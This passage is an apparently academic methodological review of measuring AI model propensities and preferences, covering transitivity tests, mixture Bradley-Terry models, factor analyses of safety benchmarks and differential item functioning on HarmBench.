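These gains are small, but the third result is encouraging because it comes from benchmarks that weren't designed to measure a propensity, and 10 of the 12 models showed an improvement. On the 360 questions, the limits may help mainly by marking which questions are unanswerable, since a model told to answer beyond its knowledge will fail exactly those.

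The classifier also performed better when given both limits of the band than when given only the midpoint. On the left-out benchmarks, using the midpoint lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.008, and the difference was statistically significant for two of three ways of rounding. This is to be expected, because a task that any agent can pass and one that only a perfectly neutral agent can pass both have a midpoint of 0, so the midpoint can't distinguish them.

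Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks. The classifiers are only indirect evidence for this, because they used each task's limits and learned from the model's own successes and failures, without using the propensity measured earlier. A direct test would put that propensity and the new task's limits into the formula and compare the predicted pass rate with the observed one.

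### Default propensities

Researchers usually want to know how a model behaves when nobody has told it to be reckless or cautious. The prompted results validate the scale for instructed biases, but a model could follow such instructions well and still have no stable tendency without them.

Llama 3.2, the smallest model in the study, had a correlation of 0.95 between instructed and measured risk aversion, but its prompted results did not predict its default. Without a system prompt, its risk aversion measured −2.79, which is extremely risk-seeking. It measured only −0.27 when told to prefer risk absolutely, and 1.33 when told to have no systematic preference. A model this small may also struggle to compare average payoffs, in which case part of the −2.79 reflects poor arithmetic.

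Other defaults are doubtful for statistical reasons. GPT-4o and o1 both measured −1.34 on risk aversion, which indicates risk-seeking, with a standard error of only 0.02. But the fit was poor, with a pseudo-R² of −0.03, where 0 is no better than assuming the same pass rate for every item. Both models also got exactly the same estimate, error and fit under the neutral prompt. Four identical results suggest a fitting problem more than a shared preference for risk. Each failed item makes the likelihood zero at the middle of its band, so the likelihood can have several separate peaks, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest. The evidence that o1 is introverted is weaker still, with an estimate of −0.94 and a standard error of 1.96.

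To establish a model's default propensity, researchers could estimate it without any biasing prompt, starting the search from many values of $\theta$ and fitting two halves of the items separately. They could also train a bias into a model through examples, without naming it in an instruction, and check whether the items detect it. This would be closer to how a model acquires its ordinary tendencies than telling it which bias to display.

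## Testing whether one ordering explains a model's choices

Describing an AI model with a list of utilities assumes that it has one stable ordering of the outcomes. Some choices conflict with this assumption. In the earlier worked example, A beat B in 80 of 100 choices and B beat C in 70, but A beat C in only 60. No single score per option with independent noise could produce all three figures. One possible explanation is that the model has several orderings and uses different ones for different answers.

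### How consistent orderings can produce a cycle

Suppose a model has three orderings of A, B and C, and uses each of them a third of the time:

| Ordering, best to worst | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Pooled answers | A, 2 in 3 | B, 2 in 3 | C, 2 in 3 |

Each ordering is consistent, but the pooled answers form a cycle. Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) uses it to show that a group's choices can be cyclic even if every member chooses consistently.

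The cycle also breaks strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. Here A should beat C at least two-thirds of the time but wins only one-third of the time, so the violation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In the 80-70-60 example, the violation is 0.2.

A mixture of orderings cannot explain every set of choices, though. Any ordering that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If 90% of a model's answers come from orderings with A above B, and 90% from orderings with B above C, then at least 80% come from orderings with both. In general,

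$$P(A \succ C) \geq P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - 1$$

Si shows that this limit still holds if the choices within each ordering are noisy, as long as they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The choices of a model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 60% therefore can't come from such a mixture of orderings. They might come from a single ordering in which A and C are hard to compare.

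Psychologists use the same limit to distinguish unstable preferences from incoherent ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied it to people who chose up to 15 times between each pair of five items. The limit is a weak test with only three options, because about two-thirds of all possible combinations of percentages satisfy it.

### A test for a single ordering

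Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ordering could explain the choices of seven open-weight models on their four tasks (jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and half-lives). Their test has four steps:

1. Calculate each item's Borda count, which is its average share of wins against the other 49 items.
2. Take every set of three items, arrange them by Borda count, and measure how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. The average shortfall is the deficit:

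$$D = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(i,j,k) \in T} \max\big(\max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\ 0\big)$$

3. Build a null model, which predicts what the choices would look like if one ordering were enough. In this model, the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their Borda counts, and never falls as the gap grows.
4. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the null model and count how many have a deficit at least as large as the real one.

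Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of choices in which item $i$ beat item $j$, and $T$ contains all 19,600 sets of three items. The simulation is necessary because chance produces some shortfalls even when a model has a single ordering.

The null model approximates utilities with Borda counts. If three items far outclass the other 47, all three win nearly all their comparisons and have similar Borda counts, however much their utilities differ. The null model can then misestimate how noisy the choices between those three should be. Researchers can check for this by simulating choices from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and counting how often the test wrongly rejects the single ordering.

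When Chawla and colleagues pooled all prompts, they rejected a single ordering in nearly every combination of model and task. One of GPT-OSS 20B's violations was a cycle in which it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

### Controls for wording, order and labels

Pooling can create violations if each wording of the prompt leads to a different ordering, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. In the 27 combinations of model and task for which they list results, the deficit exceeded the null model's average under all eight conditions, with p ≤ 0.05 each time. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine dilemmas. Differences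 between wordings therefore cannot fully explain the violations.

The separate tests are less convincing as a control for position bias, because a fixed order does nothing to reduce the bias. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 5, 4 and 0, and the model has a bias of 3 towards the first option. The researcher always lists C before A and B, and A before B. The model then chooses A over B 98% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to choose A over C at least 98% of the time, so the model violates it despite having one ordering.

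Averaging over both orders removes this effect when the bias is constant. The pooled data do this but also combine the wordings. A better control would average over both orders for a fixed wording.

Neither test controls for the letters that label the options, because each pair keeps its letters under all eight conditions. Suppose a model finds three items equally good but chooses the one with the earlier letter in the alphabet 73% of the time. Because the letters are random, its choices across the three pairs will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

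### What a rejection shows

Even a perfectly controlled test would reject only a single ordering with equal noise. Chawla and colleagues state that all Thurstone models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this isn't true when some outcomes are noisier than others. Take outcomes A, B and C with mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1:

| Pair | Gap in means divided by combined noise | Share won by the first |
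|---|---|---|
| A over B | $1/\sqrt{3^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.33$ | 63% |
| B over C | $1/\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} = 7.07$ | Almost 100% |
| A over C | $2/\sqrt{3^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.67$ | 75% |

A should beat C almost every time but does so in only 75% of choices. This violates the test by about 25 points, even though the means give a single ordering. Failing the test therefore doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives every outcome its own variance.

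Thurstone's model cannot produce a true cycle, however. In any pair, the outcome with the higher mean is chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances. A cycle would require A's mean to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) proves a stronger result, which also covers normal noise that is correlated between outcomes. The percentage of times A beats C must be higher than the lower of the other two percentages, unless all three are equal. Choices with this property are called moderately transitive. The 75% in the table passes because it is above 63%, but the 60% in the 80-70-60 example fails because it is below 70%.

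The difficulty of a comparison can have a similar effect. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo in which people picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. People chose it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% over the one with a different shape. Area gives a single correct ordering, but the choices break strong stochastic transitivity.

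The table below gives the lowest share of choices for A over C that each explanation allows:

| A over B | B over C | One ordering, equal noise | One ordering, unequal or correlated normal noise | One ordering, some pairs much harder to compare | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 80% | Just above 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 80% |

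A share of 60% in the first row rules out both kinds of noise, but it doesn't establish a mixture because hard comparisons could still explain it. A share below 50% in the second row would create a true cycle, which no single-ordering explanation allows.

Strong stochastic transitivity can fail under inconsistencies much weaker than those that produce a true cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits a set of comparisons into a part that follows a ranking and a circular part. In one example, the ranking puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C, while the circular part favours A over B, B over C and C over A. Strong transitivity fails once the circular part exceeds half a unit, but a true cycle appears only when it exceeds two units. A study should therefore report true cycles and violations of moderate transitivity separately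 from the average deficit.

GPT-OSS's cycle suggests that unequal noise isn't the whole explanation, at least for that model. But cycles were rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. The seven open-weight models have between 7 and 35 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to larger models.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested 20 open models on choices between gambles and reported substantial, systematic violations of transitivity in many of them. They checked separately for true cycles and for choices that no mixture of orderings could produce, and a model can pass either check while failing the other.

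The second check also depends on temperature. Suppose a model answers a fixed set of prompts with single tokens, and at temperature 1 it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. No mixture of orderings can produce these choices, because A would have to beat C at least 46% of the time and does so only 27% of the time. At temperature 2, the same logits reduce each 73% to 62%. A would then have to beat C at least 24% of the time and does so 38% of the time, so a mixture can produce the choices even though the cycle remains.

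### The mixture Bradley-Terry model

Chawla and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving an AI model several sets of utilities, which they call components. For each answer, the model draws component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then either picks an option at random, with probability $\alpha_k$, or follows that component's utilities $\theta_k$. The chance of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

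$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right]$$

The random-choice term is there because language models sometimes write that they are picking at random, especially in hard moral dilemmas. If a component has $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, the probability of choosing the higher-utility option is only 90%, even when the utility gap is huge.

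To estimate the model, Chawla and colleagues allow up to five components and use a prior that favours uneven weights. The first component takes a random share of the total weight, the second takes a random share of what remains, and so on. The setting $\gamma$ controls how quickly the remaining weight shrinks. They draw 16,000 plausible sets of parameter values in four separate runs, and if the runs disagree, the fit has not converged.

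The choice of $\gamma$ could affect the results. With 98,000 comparisons, their approximate formula for the prior expected number of components gives 1.4 for $\gamma = 0.1$ and 6.1 for $\gamma = 0.5$. Their simulations used these two values, and refitting the real data with both would show whether the results depend on the prior.

They summarise the weights as an effective number of components:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right)$$

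Two components with equal weights give 2, and weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The formula doesn't account for how much the orderings differ, so two nearly identical components with equal weights also give 2.

### How many components the models have

The table gives the effective number of components. Brackets show the median excess deficit, in percentage points, from the tests with fixed wording and order. An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly.

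| AI model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (7.8) | 1.64* (2.4) | 4.08 (2.1) | 2.99 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (2.6) | 2.00 (1.2) | 1.99 (1.9) | 2.18 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (8.6) | 1.00 (2.8) | 1.00 (4.1) | 1.00 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (3.3) | 3.12 (1.1) | 1.00 (3.1) | 1.00 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (9.2) | 3.49* (5.8) | 1.00 (7.7) | 4.86 (6.3) |
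| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (3.9) | 1.88 (3.8) | 4.48 (5.5) | 3.03 (3.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (8.6) | 1.00 (1.7) | 2.97* (not listed) | 1.11 (0.02) |

In eight of the 28 combinations, the mixture has only one component even though the earlier test rejected a single ordering under every condition. OLMo's excess deficit on half-lives is 7.7 points with a one-component mixture, while GPT-OSS's on jokes is 1.2 points with a two-component mixture. A violation of strong stochastic transitivity is therefore poor evidence of several orderings. Letter effects or errors specific to particular pairs could produce this pattern, because a few orderings cannot describe shifts that vary arbitrarily from pair to pair.

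### Moral dilemmas and the human comparison

The Moral Machine data also include people's choices from an online experiment about self-driving cars. The mixture splits these choices into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, represents choices that protect children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, represents choices that protect doctors, executives and others of high status who obey the law, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Chawla and colleagues do not interpret the third, which has the remaining 15%.

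Gemma 4 31B has one component, and its ordering resembles that of the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B has two, and neither matches any human component that Chawla and colleagues could name. One of them favours sparing pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers. The two models' overall rankings are almost unrelated (correlation 0.06).

Gemma 4's choices agree with the most common human view better than the older, smaller model's did, but it has no component for the view behind a quarter of the human choices. Chawla and colleagues conclude that Gemma 4 "succeeds at alignment" where the older model did not. Whether this counts as success depends on whether a model should follow the majority or represent the range of opinion.

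The components also mean different things for people and models. The human data pool many individuals, so a component can correspond to a group of people who share a view. A language model's data come from repeated queries to one system, so its components can't correspond to such groups.

Chawla and colleagues also found models, such as Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS, whose overall rankings agree even though some of the components of those rankings disagree. This could matter to users, because each user receives a single answer, not an average of many. But the comparison is only as reliable as the components.

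### Predicting held-out pairs

Adding components to a mixture always allows a closer fit to the data, so Chawla and colleagues tested whether it also improves predictions. They divided the item pairs into five groups, fitted the statistical models to four and predicted the choices in the fifth. The mixture predicted at least as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with or without the random-choice term, in most combinations of AI model and task. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

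Chawla and colleagues' estimates are clearly above one component for five of the seven models on jokes and for four on city populations, including OLMo at 4.86. These estimates contradict their explanation that the results are weak because models have close to one component on these tasks. If the extra components barely improve predictions there, they may not represent orderings that the models use.

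The gains on the other two tasks are better evidence against a single ordering with equal noise, because the held-out pairs were not used to fit the models. But the comparison did not include Thurstone's model with separate variances, which adds one parameter per item, whereas each extra mixture component adds a new set of utilities. Until researchers compare that model with the mixture on the same held-out pairs, the gains support a more flexible model but don't show that it has to be a mixture.

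### Limits of the component estimates

The highest component counts are the least reliable. DeepSeek's 4.89 on the Moral Machine dilemmas and OLMo's 4.86 on populations are close to the cap of five, so a fit with a higher cap might find more. In simulations with known answers, recovery was poorer with five components, especially when their orderings were similar. It also failed when random choice dominated the answers. Chawla and colleagues report good recovery with up to four components, but their main simulations used one, two, three or five, not four.

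Correlated noise can also look like a mixture of orderings. For example, a model might judge all executives a little more harshly in one answer than in the next. A result by He and Natenzon provides a partial check, since normally distributed noise of this kind cannot violate moderate transitivity. If a model's choices satisfy moderate transitivity, the check cannot distinguish correlated noise from a mixture.

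A further problem is that different mixtures can produce the same percentages. Two quite different mixtures both give the 80-70-60 example:

| Ordering, best to worst | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 50% |
| C, A, B | 20% | 30% |
| B, C, A | 10% | 10% |
| C, B, A | 10% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 10% |

Having 50 items and assuming logistic curves narrows the possibilities, but the answer then depends partly on the logistic assumption. Repeating the same comparisons more times wouldn't help, because it only makes the percentages more precise.

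### Telling plural values from confusion or context

Chawla and colleagues interpret multiple components as plural values on jokes and moral dilemmas, but as "structured confusion" on factual questions. The component counts provide little support for this distinction, since they average 2.4 on jokes and moral dilemmas and 2.3 on the factual tasks.

DeepSeek's answers about city populations show how confusion can produce components. Two components with a combined weight of 41% rank Denver third among the 50 cities, while the largest component ranks it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Population is a matter of fact, so these conflicting rankings can't come from different values, and a model's several orderings of pedestrians may not either.

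Researchers could test for confusion by supplying the missing information. If the prompt lists every city's population, components that come from gaps in the model's knowledge should disappear. Moral dilemmas have no such list, but a model may still misunderstand the question. The prompt asks whom to sacrifice, and a model that sometimes reads it as asking whom to save would produce two opposite orderings. Researchers could check for this by asking the question both ways and having the model state what will happen to the person it selects.

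Dependence on context is easier to test, because researchers already know the wording and order of each query. They can keep the orderings the same across conditions and estimate their weights separately for each condition. If one ordering has a weight of 90% when the prompt assigns the role of a comedian and 10% when it doesn't, the role largely determines which ordering the model uses. This would help predict the model's behaviour, but it would not show that the model switches between value systems when the prompt stays the same.

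To show that an AI model has plural values, researchers need evidence that links one choice to another. The mixture model draws a new component for every answer, so the existing data cannot show whether an ordering persists from one choice to the next. Researchers could ask for several choices in one response, using different people in each dilemma so that the AI model can't repeat an earlier answer. If the AI model has the two main human orderings, then when it saves a child over an executive, it should be more likely than average to save a pregnant woman over a doctor in the same response. For models that reason before answering, researchers could also check whether the stated reasons change with the component, for example from the victims' vulnerability to their social status.

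## Testing whether one dimension explains differences between models

Even if each AI model has a single stable ordering of outcomes, models may differ in several unrelated ways. Anyone who ranks models on a leaderboard by one safety score assumes that one dimension captures the differences between them. So does a researcher who combines forced choices, ratings and file tasks into one score for deference to human oversight. If the assumption is wrong, two models with equal scores may behave quite differently.

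### Factor analysis

The usual test is factor analysis. A factor is a latent dimension that several measures share, and a loading is how strongly one measure depends on it. With one factor $F$, model $m$'s standardised score on measure $i$ is

$$x_{mi} = \lambda_i F_m + e_{mi}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the loading and $e_{mi}$ is everything specific to that measure. The correlation between two measures should then equal the product of their loadings. If four measures have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the last two should correlate at 0.30. If they actually correlate at 0.70, they share something besides the factor. The test needs at least four measures, because one factor can reproduce almost any set of positive correlations among three.

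The procedure has five steps:

1. Correlate every pair of measures across models. Negative correlations and separate clusters are early signs of more than one dimension.
2. Fit one factor, then two, then more, and record how much of the variance they explain. This share rises with every added factor, so it cannot settle the number of factors by itself.
3. Run a parallel analysis. This compares the variance along each successive dimension, called its eigenvalue, with the eigenvalues of random data of the same size. The researcher keeps the dimensions that beat the random ones.
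4. Check fit indices. RMSEA measures how badly the factors reproduce the observed correlations, allowing for the model's complexity, and by convention a value below 0.06 is a close fit. CFI measures the improvement over a model with no correlations at all, and should exceed 0.95.
5. Predict responses that were left out of the fitting. Factors that only describe noise make these predictions worse.

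The structure that fits best may not be the one that best predicts held-out responses. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six factor structures on results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The structure with the best RMSEA (0.04) combined a general factor with correlated factors for each benchmark, but its AUROC on held-out responses was only 0.77. A single general factor had a slightly worse RMSEA (0.06) but an AUROC of 0.90. Two structures with uncorrelated benchmark factors predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.95. One of these also had a general factor, making it a bifactor model, and fitted much better than the other.

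### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied factor analysis to eight safety benchmarks. Of their 192 models, 134 had a valid score on every item. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model eight trait estimates, and then looked for factors behind those estimates. As a check, they also fitted one to four dimensions directly to the items and predicted the responses of AI models left out of the fitting. The last column of the table shows their totals divided by the number of responses. This is the log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual response, and lower is better.

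| Factors | Variance explained | Fit of the factor model | Log-loss on left-out models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88 | 0.394 |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97 | 0.384 |
| 4 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.380 |

One factor is clearly too few, but the case for three over two is weaker. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and BIC favoured two in the item-level check. RMSEA did not show a close fit for any number of factors. The CFI of 0.97 is weaker evidence of good fit than it would usually be, because three factors have 21 free values with which to reproduce just 28 correlations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the three-factor solution but consider only "at least two" a robust conclusion.

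They name the three factors as follows:

- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all test refusal of harmful requests, load on one end, and OR-Bench-Hard loads on the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and each correlates with OR-Bench-Hard at about −0.7.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor rests on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.01.
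- **Contextual harm.** This factor rests on AdvBench and the medical benchmark Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

The negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard makes a single safety score misleading. Take two invented models:

| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 95% | 90% | 25% | 70% |
| Balanced model | 75% | 70% | 65% | 70% |

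The strict and balanced models have the same average, but the strict model refuses 75% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard and the balanced model refuses 35%. If the balanced model's developer makes it refuse more requests of every kind, so that its scores become 85%, 80% and 50%, its average rises to 72%. The two harm benchmarks measure nearly the same behaviour, so the average includes the gain from refusing more harmful requests twice, but the loss from refusing more harmless ones only once.

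### Traits or scoring methods

The three factors coincide with the way the responses were scored:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | A classifier and a text-similarity model |

Some of these may therefore be method factors, meaning variation that measures share because they use the same format or judge. String matching, for example, usually looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A model that refuses in unusual words would then get misleading scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and the two benchmarks would correlate even if they measured different traits.

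The content of the benchmarks makes this explanation more plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, like HarmBench, as tests of refusing harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. Health-ORSC's positive correlation with AdvBench is also surprising. Its creators present it as a measure of over-refusal, so one would expect strict models to do badly on it, as they do on OR-Bench-Hard. The correlation would make sense if string matching counted refusal phrases as passes on both benchmarks.

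The perfect match between the benchmark groups and the judges is weaker evidence than the 210 ways of dividing eight benchmarks into one group of four and two pairs would suggest. The content of the four refusal benchmarks is an obvious explanation for why they group together, and the other four can form pairs in only three ways. The two truthfulness benchmarks also don't share a judge, since one uses a classifier and the other a similarity model, which work differently.

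A shared judge could contribute to the negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard. If language-model judges tend to classify one AI model's hedged answers as refusals, that model's HarmBench score goes up and its OR-Bench-Hard score goes down. But a real trait is the better explanation, because a correlation of −0.7 is strong and a model that becomes more cautious should refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

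Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't test for method factors, but they caution that their factor names summarise patterns of loadings and are not necessarily "validated constructs". The two smaller factors would be fragile even without the problem of judges, because each has only two benchmarks. For one of these factors, the benchmarks are TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which correlate at 0.52. If the factor is unrelated to the others, the loadings could both be 0.72, or they could be 0.95 and 0.55, so we can't tell from the correlation which benchmark is the better measure.

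A direct test would be to rescore all the stored responses with one common judge and repeat the factor analysis. If AdvBench then loaded on the refusal factor, "contextual harm" would turn out to be mostly a product of string matching. This test wouldn't require new responses from the 192 models.

### Dimensions within HarmBench

The eight-benchmark analysis starts from one trait estimate per benchmark. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether one trait is enough to explain the differences between models on HarmBench. They used published results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests run at Stanford. Three other datasets in the collection might also measure refusal of harmful requests, but their results varied too little to analyse because models passed 92–94% of the items, compared with 67% on HarmBench.

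The HarmBench items in this data set are 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests embedded in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden responses. They did this for five random splits.

| Statistical model | Average log-loss on hidden responses |
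|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One dimension, Rasch (equal discriminations) | 0.330 |
| One dimension, three-parameter (adds a minimum pass rate) | 0.322 |
| One dimension per kind of item, Rasch | 0.263 |
| One dimension per kind of item, two-parameter | 0.258 |
| One dimension per harm topic (seven), two-parameter | 0.255 |

The 0.470 result is unfair to the single-dimension view. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. The reported AIC values imply that it fitted much worse, which suggests that the fitting program failed to find the best solution. Stewart and colleagues rightly use the three-parameter version of the one-dimensional model for their main comparison. The three-dimensional model outperforms it in all five splits, and three dimensions also do better than one when both models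 are Rasch models.

Reducing log-loss from 0.322 to 0.258 raises the typical probability assigned to the actual response from about 72% to 77%. For comparison, predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The one-dimensional model therefore predicts most of what the three-dimensional model does, partly because both account for item difficulty.

Copyright accounts for much of the separation between traits. The trait for direct requests correlates at 0.785 with the trait for contextual requests, but only at 0.451 with the copyright trait. If the traits are normally distributed, about one pair of models in five would swap order between direct and contextual requests, compared with about one in three between direct requests and copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's copyright results depend mostly on which texts it memorised in training,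 not on whether it judges a request harmful. When they removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved prediction in every split, but lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

The same two language models judged every item, so a change of judge between item types cannot explain these dimensions, as it might for the eight benchmarks. The results show that one dimension is too few for this pool of models, but the hidden responses came from models that also supplied training data, so the results do not show that the same three dimensions would appear in a new pool.

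### Differential item functioning

If one trait explains the responses to HarmBench, two models with the same level of that trait should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever developed them. An item shows differential item functioning if their chances of passing it depend on the developer. In a study of deference to human oversight, an item that repeated phrases from one developer's training guidelines could be easier for that developer's models than for other models at the same level of deference.

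Stewart and colleagues tested for this with the Mantel-Haenszel method, which sorts models into bands of similar ability and compares developers within each band. The comparison produces a common odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

For band $s$, $A_s$ and $B_s$ are the numbers of the first developer's models that pass and fail the item, $C_s$ and $D_s$ are the same counts for the second developer, and $N_s$ is the total number of models. Here is an invented example with two bands of ten models:

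| Ability band | Developer 1 | Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 pass, 3 fail | 1 passes, 3 fail |
| High | 6 pass, 1 fails | 2 pass, 1 fails |

The ratio is $(0.9 + 0.6)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 3$, so at similar ability the odds of passing are three times as high for Developer 1's models. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Because the method compares models of similar ability, a gap in average scores doesn't count as differential item functioning. Closed models passed 77.6% of HarmBench items and open models passed 50.7%, but Stewart and colleagues flagged no items when they compared the two groups.

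When 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models were matched on a single HarmBench score, 13 of the 398 items exceeded a strict cutoff for differences between the two groups. The cutoff was set by simulating 5,000 data sets without any such differences. When the models were matched separately on direct, contextual and copyright items, only one item exceeded the cutoff.

We would expect this if a single score combines several traits. Suppose one developer's models are better at refusing copyright requests and another's are better at refusing requests in context. Models with equal total scores will then differ on individual items, and matching them on their scores for each kind of item removes the difference.

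The fall from 13 to 1 exaggerates how much disappears, though. With a looser cutoff that treats each item separately, the number of flagged items fell from 94 to 50, and chance alone should produce about 20. Matching on each kind of item can also hide real differences, because the trait estimate comes from the same items being tested. If one developer trained its models to refuse all copyright requests, that would look like a higher copyright trait. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and add that similarity among one developer's models may have inflated the original 13.

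### A strong factor in questionnaires

Even when one factor dominates, it may not be the trait researchers wanted to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people, on subjects such as personality, anxiety and values. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and calculated the principal components, which are the weighted sums of the scores that capture the most variance. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. The first also correlated above 0.5 in absolute value with 32 of the 45 questionnaires, including those on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty.

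To find out what this component represents, three psychology students rated 289 items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. In a regression including all six properties, two were clearly associated with the component. Models high on the component tended to give higher ratings to items that describe inner experiences (a standardised coefficient of 0.233) and lower ratings to items that make the respondent look good, a property called social desirability (−0.406). A questionnaire designed to detect socially desirable answers had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with the component.

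A model's scores for empathy and anxiety may therefore both depend on how readily it claims to have feelings and how strongly it favours approved answers. Ratings of outcomes that matter for AI welfare, such as leaving a distressing conversation, could depend on the same tendencies. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human instead, the typical variance between models fell by about 61%. This fits the idea that models differ in how they describe themselves, but asking for a typical human's answers would by itself also reduce the variance.

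There are two reasons to be cautious about this interpretation. First, the six rated properties together explain only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items relate to the component. Second, the 47.1% describes summary scores, each of which Plisiecki and colleagues built from the leading factor or component of the models' responses. A response habit that affects every questionnaire therefore had a good chance of dominating these scores.

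The signs of some items look doubtful too. Seven of the ten most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, BIS/BAS. Its standard form numbers the answers from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the models saw that version and nobody reversed the scores, a high number meant disagreement. This wouldn't change the 47.1%, which doesn't depend on the direction in which a whole questionnaire is scored, but it would distort the coefficients for inner experience and social desirability.

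The component also isn't simply a company's policy on how its models describe themselves. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 1.42 and −10.34. Scores across all 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, so the gap between these two was almost two-thirds of the range.

### Model size and shared ancestry

A shared cause can make unrelated traits look like one. Suppose that refusal of harmful requests and accuracy on medical questions each correlate at 0.7 with the logarithm of model size, and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, and a factor analysis will combine them. A partial correlation removes the effect of size $z$:

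$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here it is zero. If the observed correlation were 0.60 instead, about 0.22 would remain.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors, and model size predicted 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Adjusting for size only reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks share something besides size, and Kearns goes too far in concluding that such a factor is a proxy for size.

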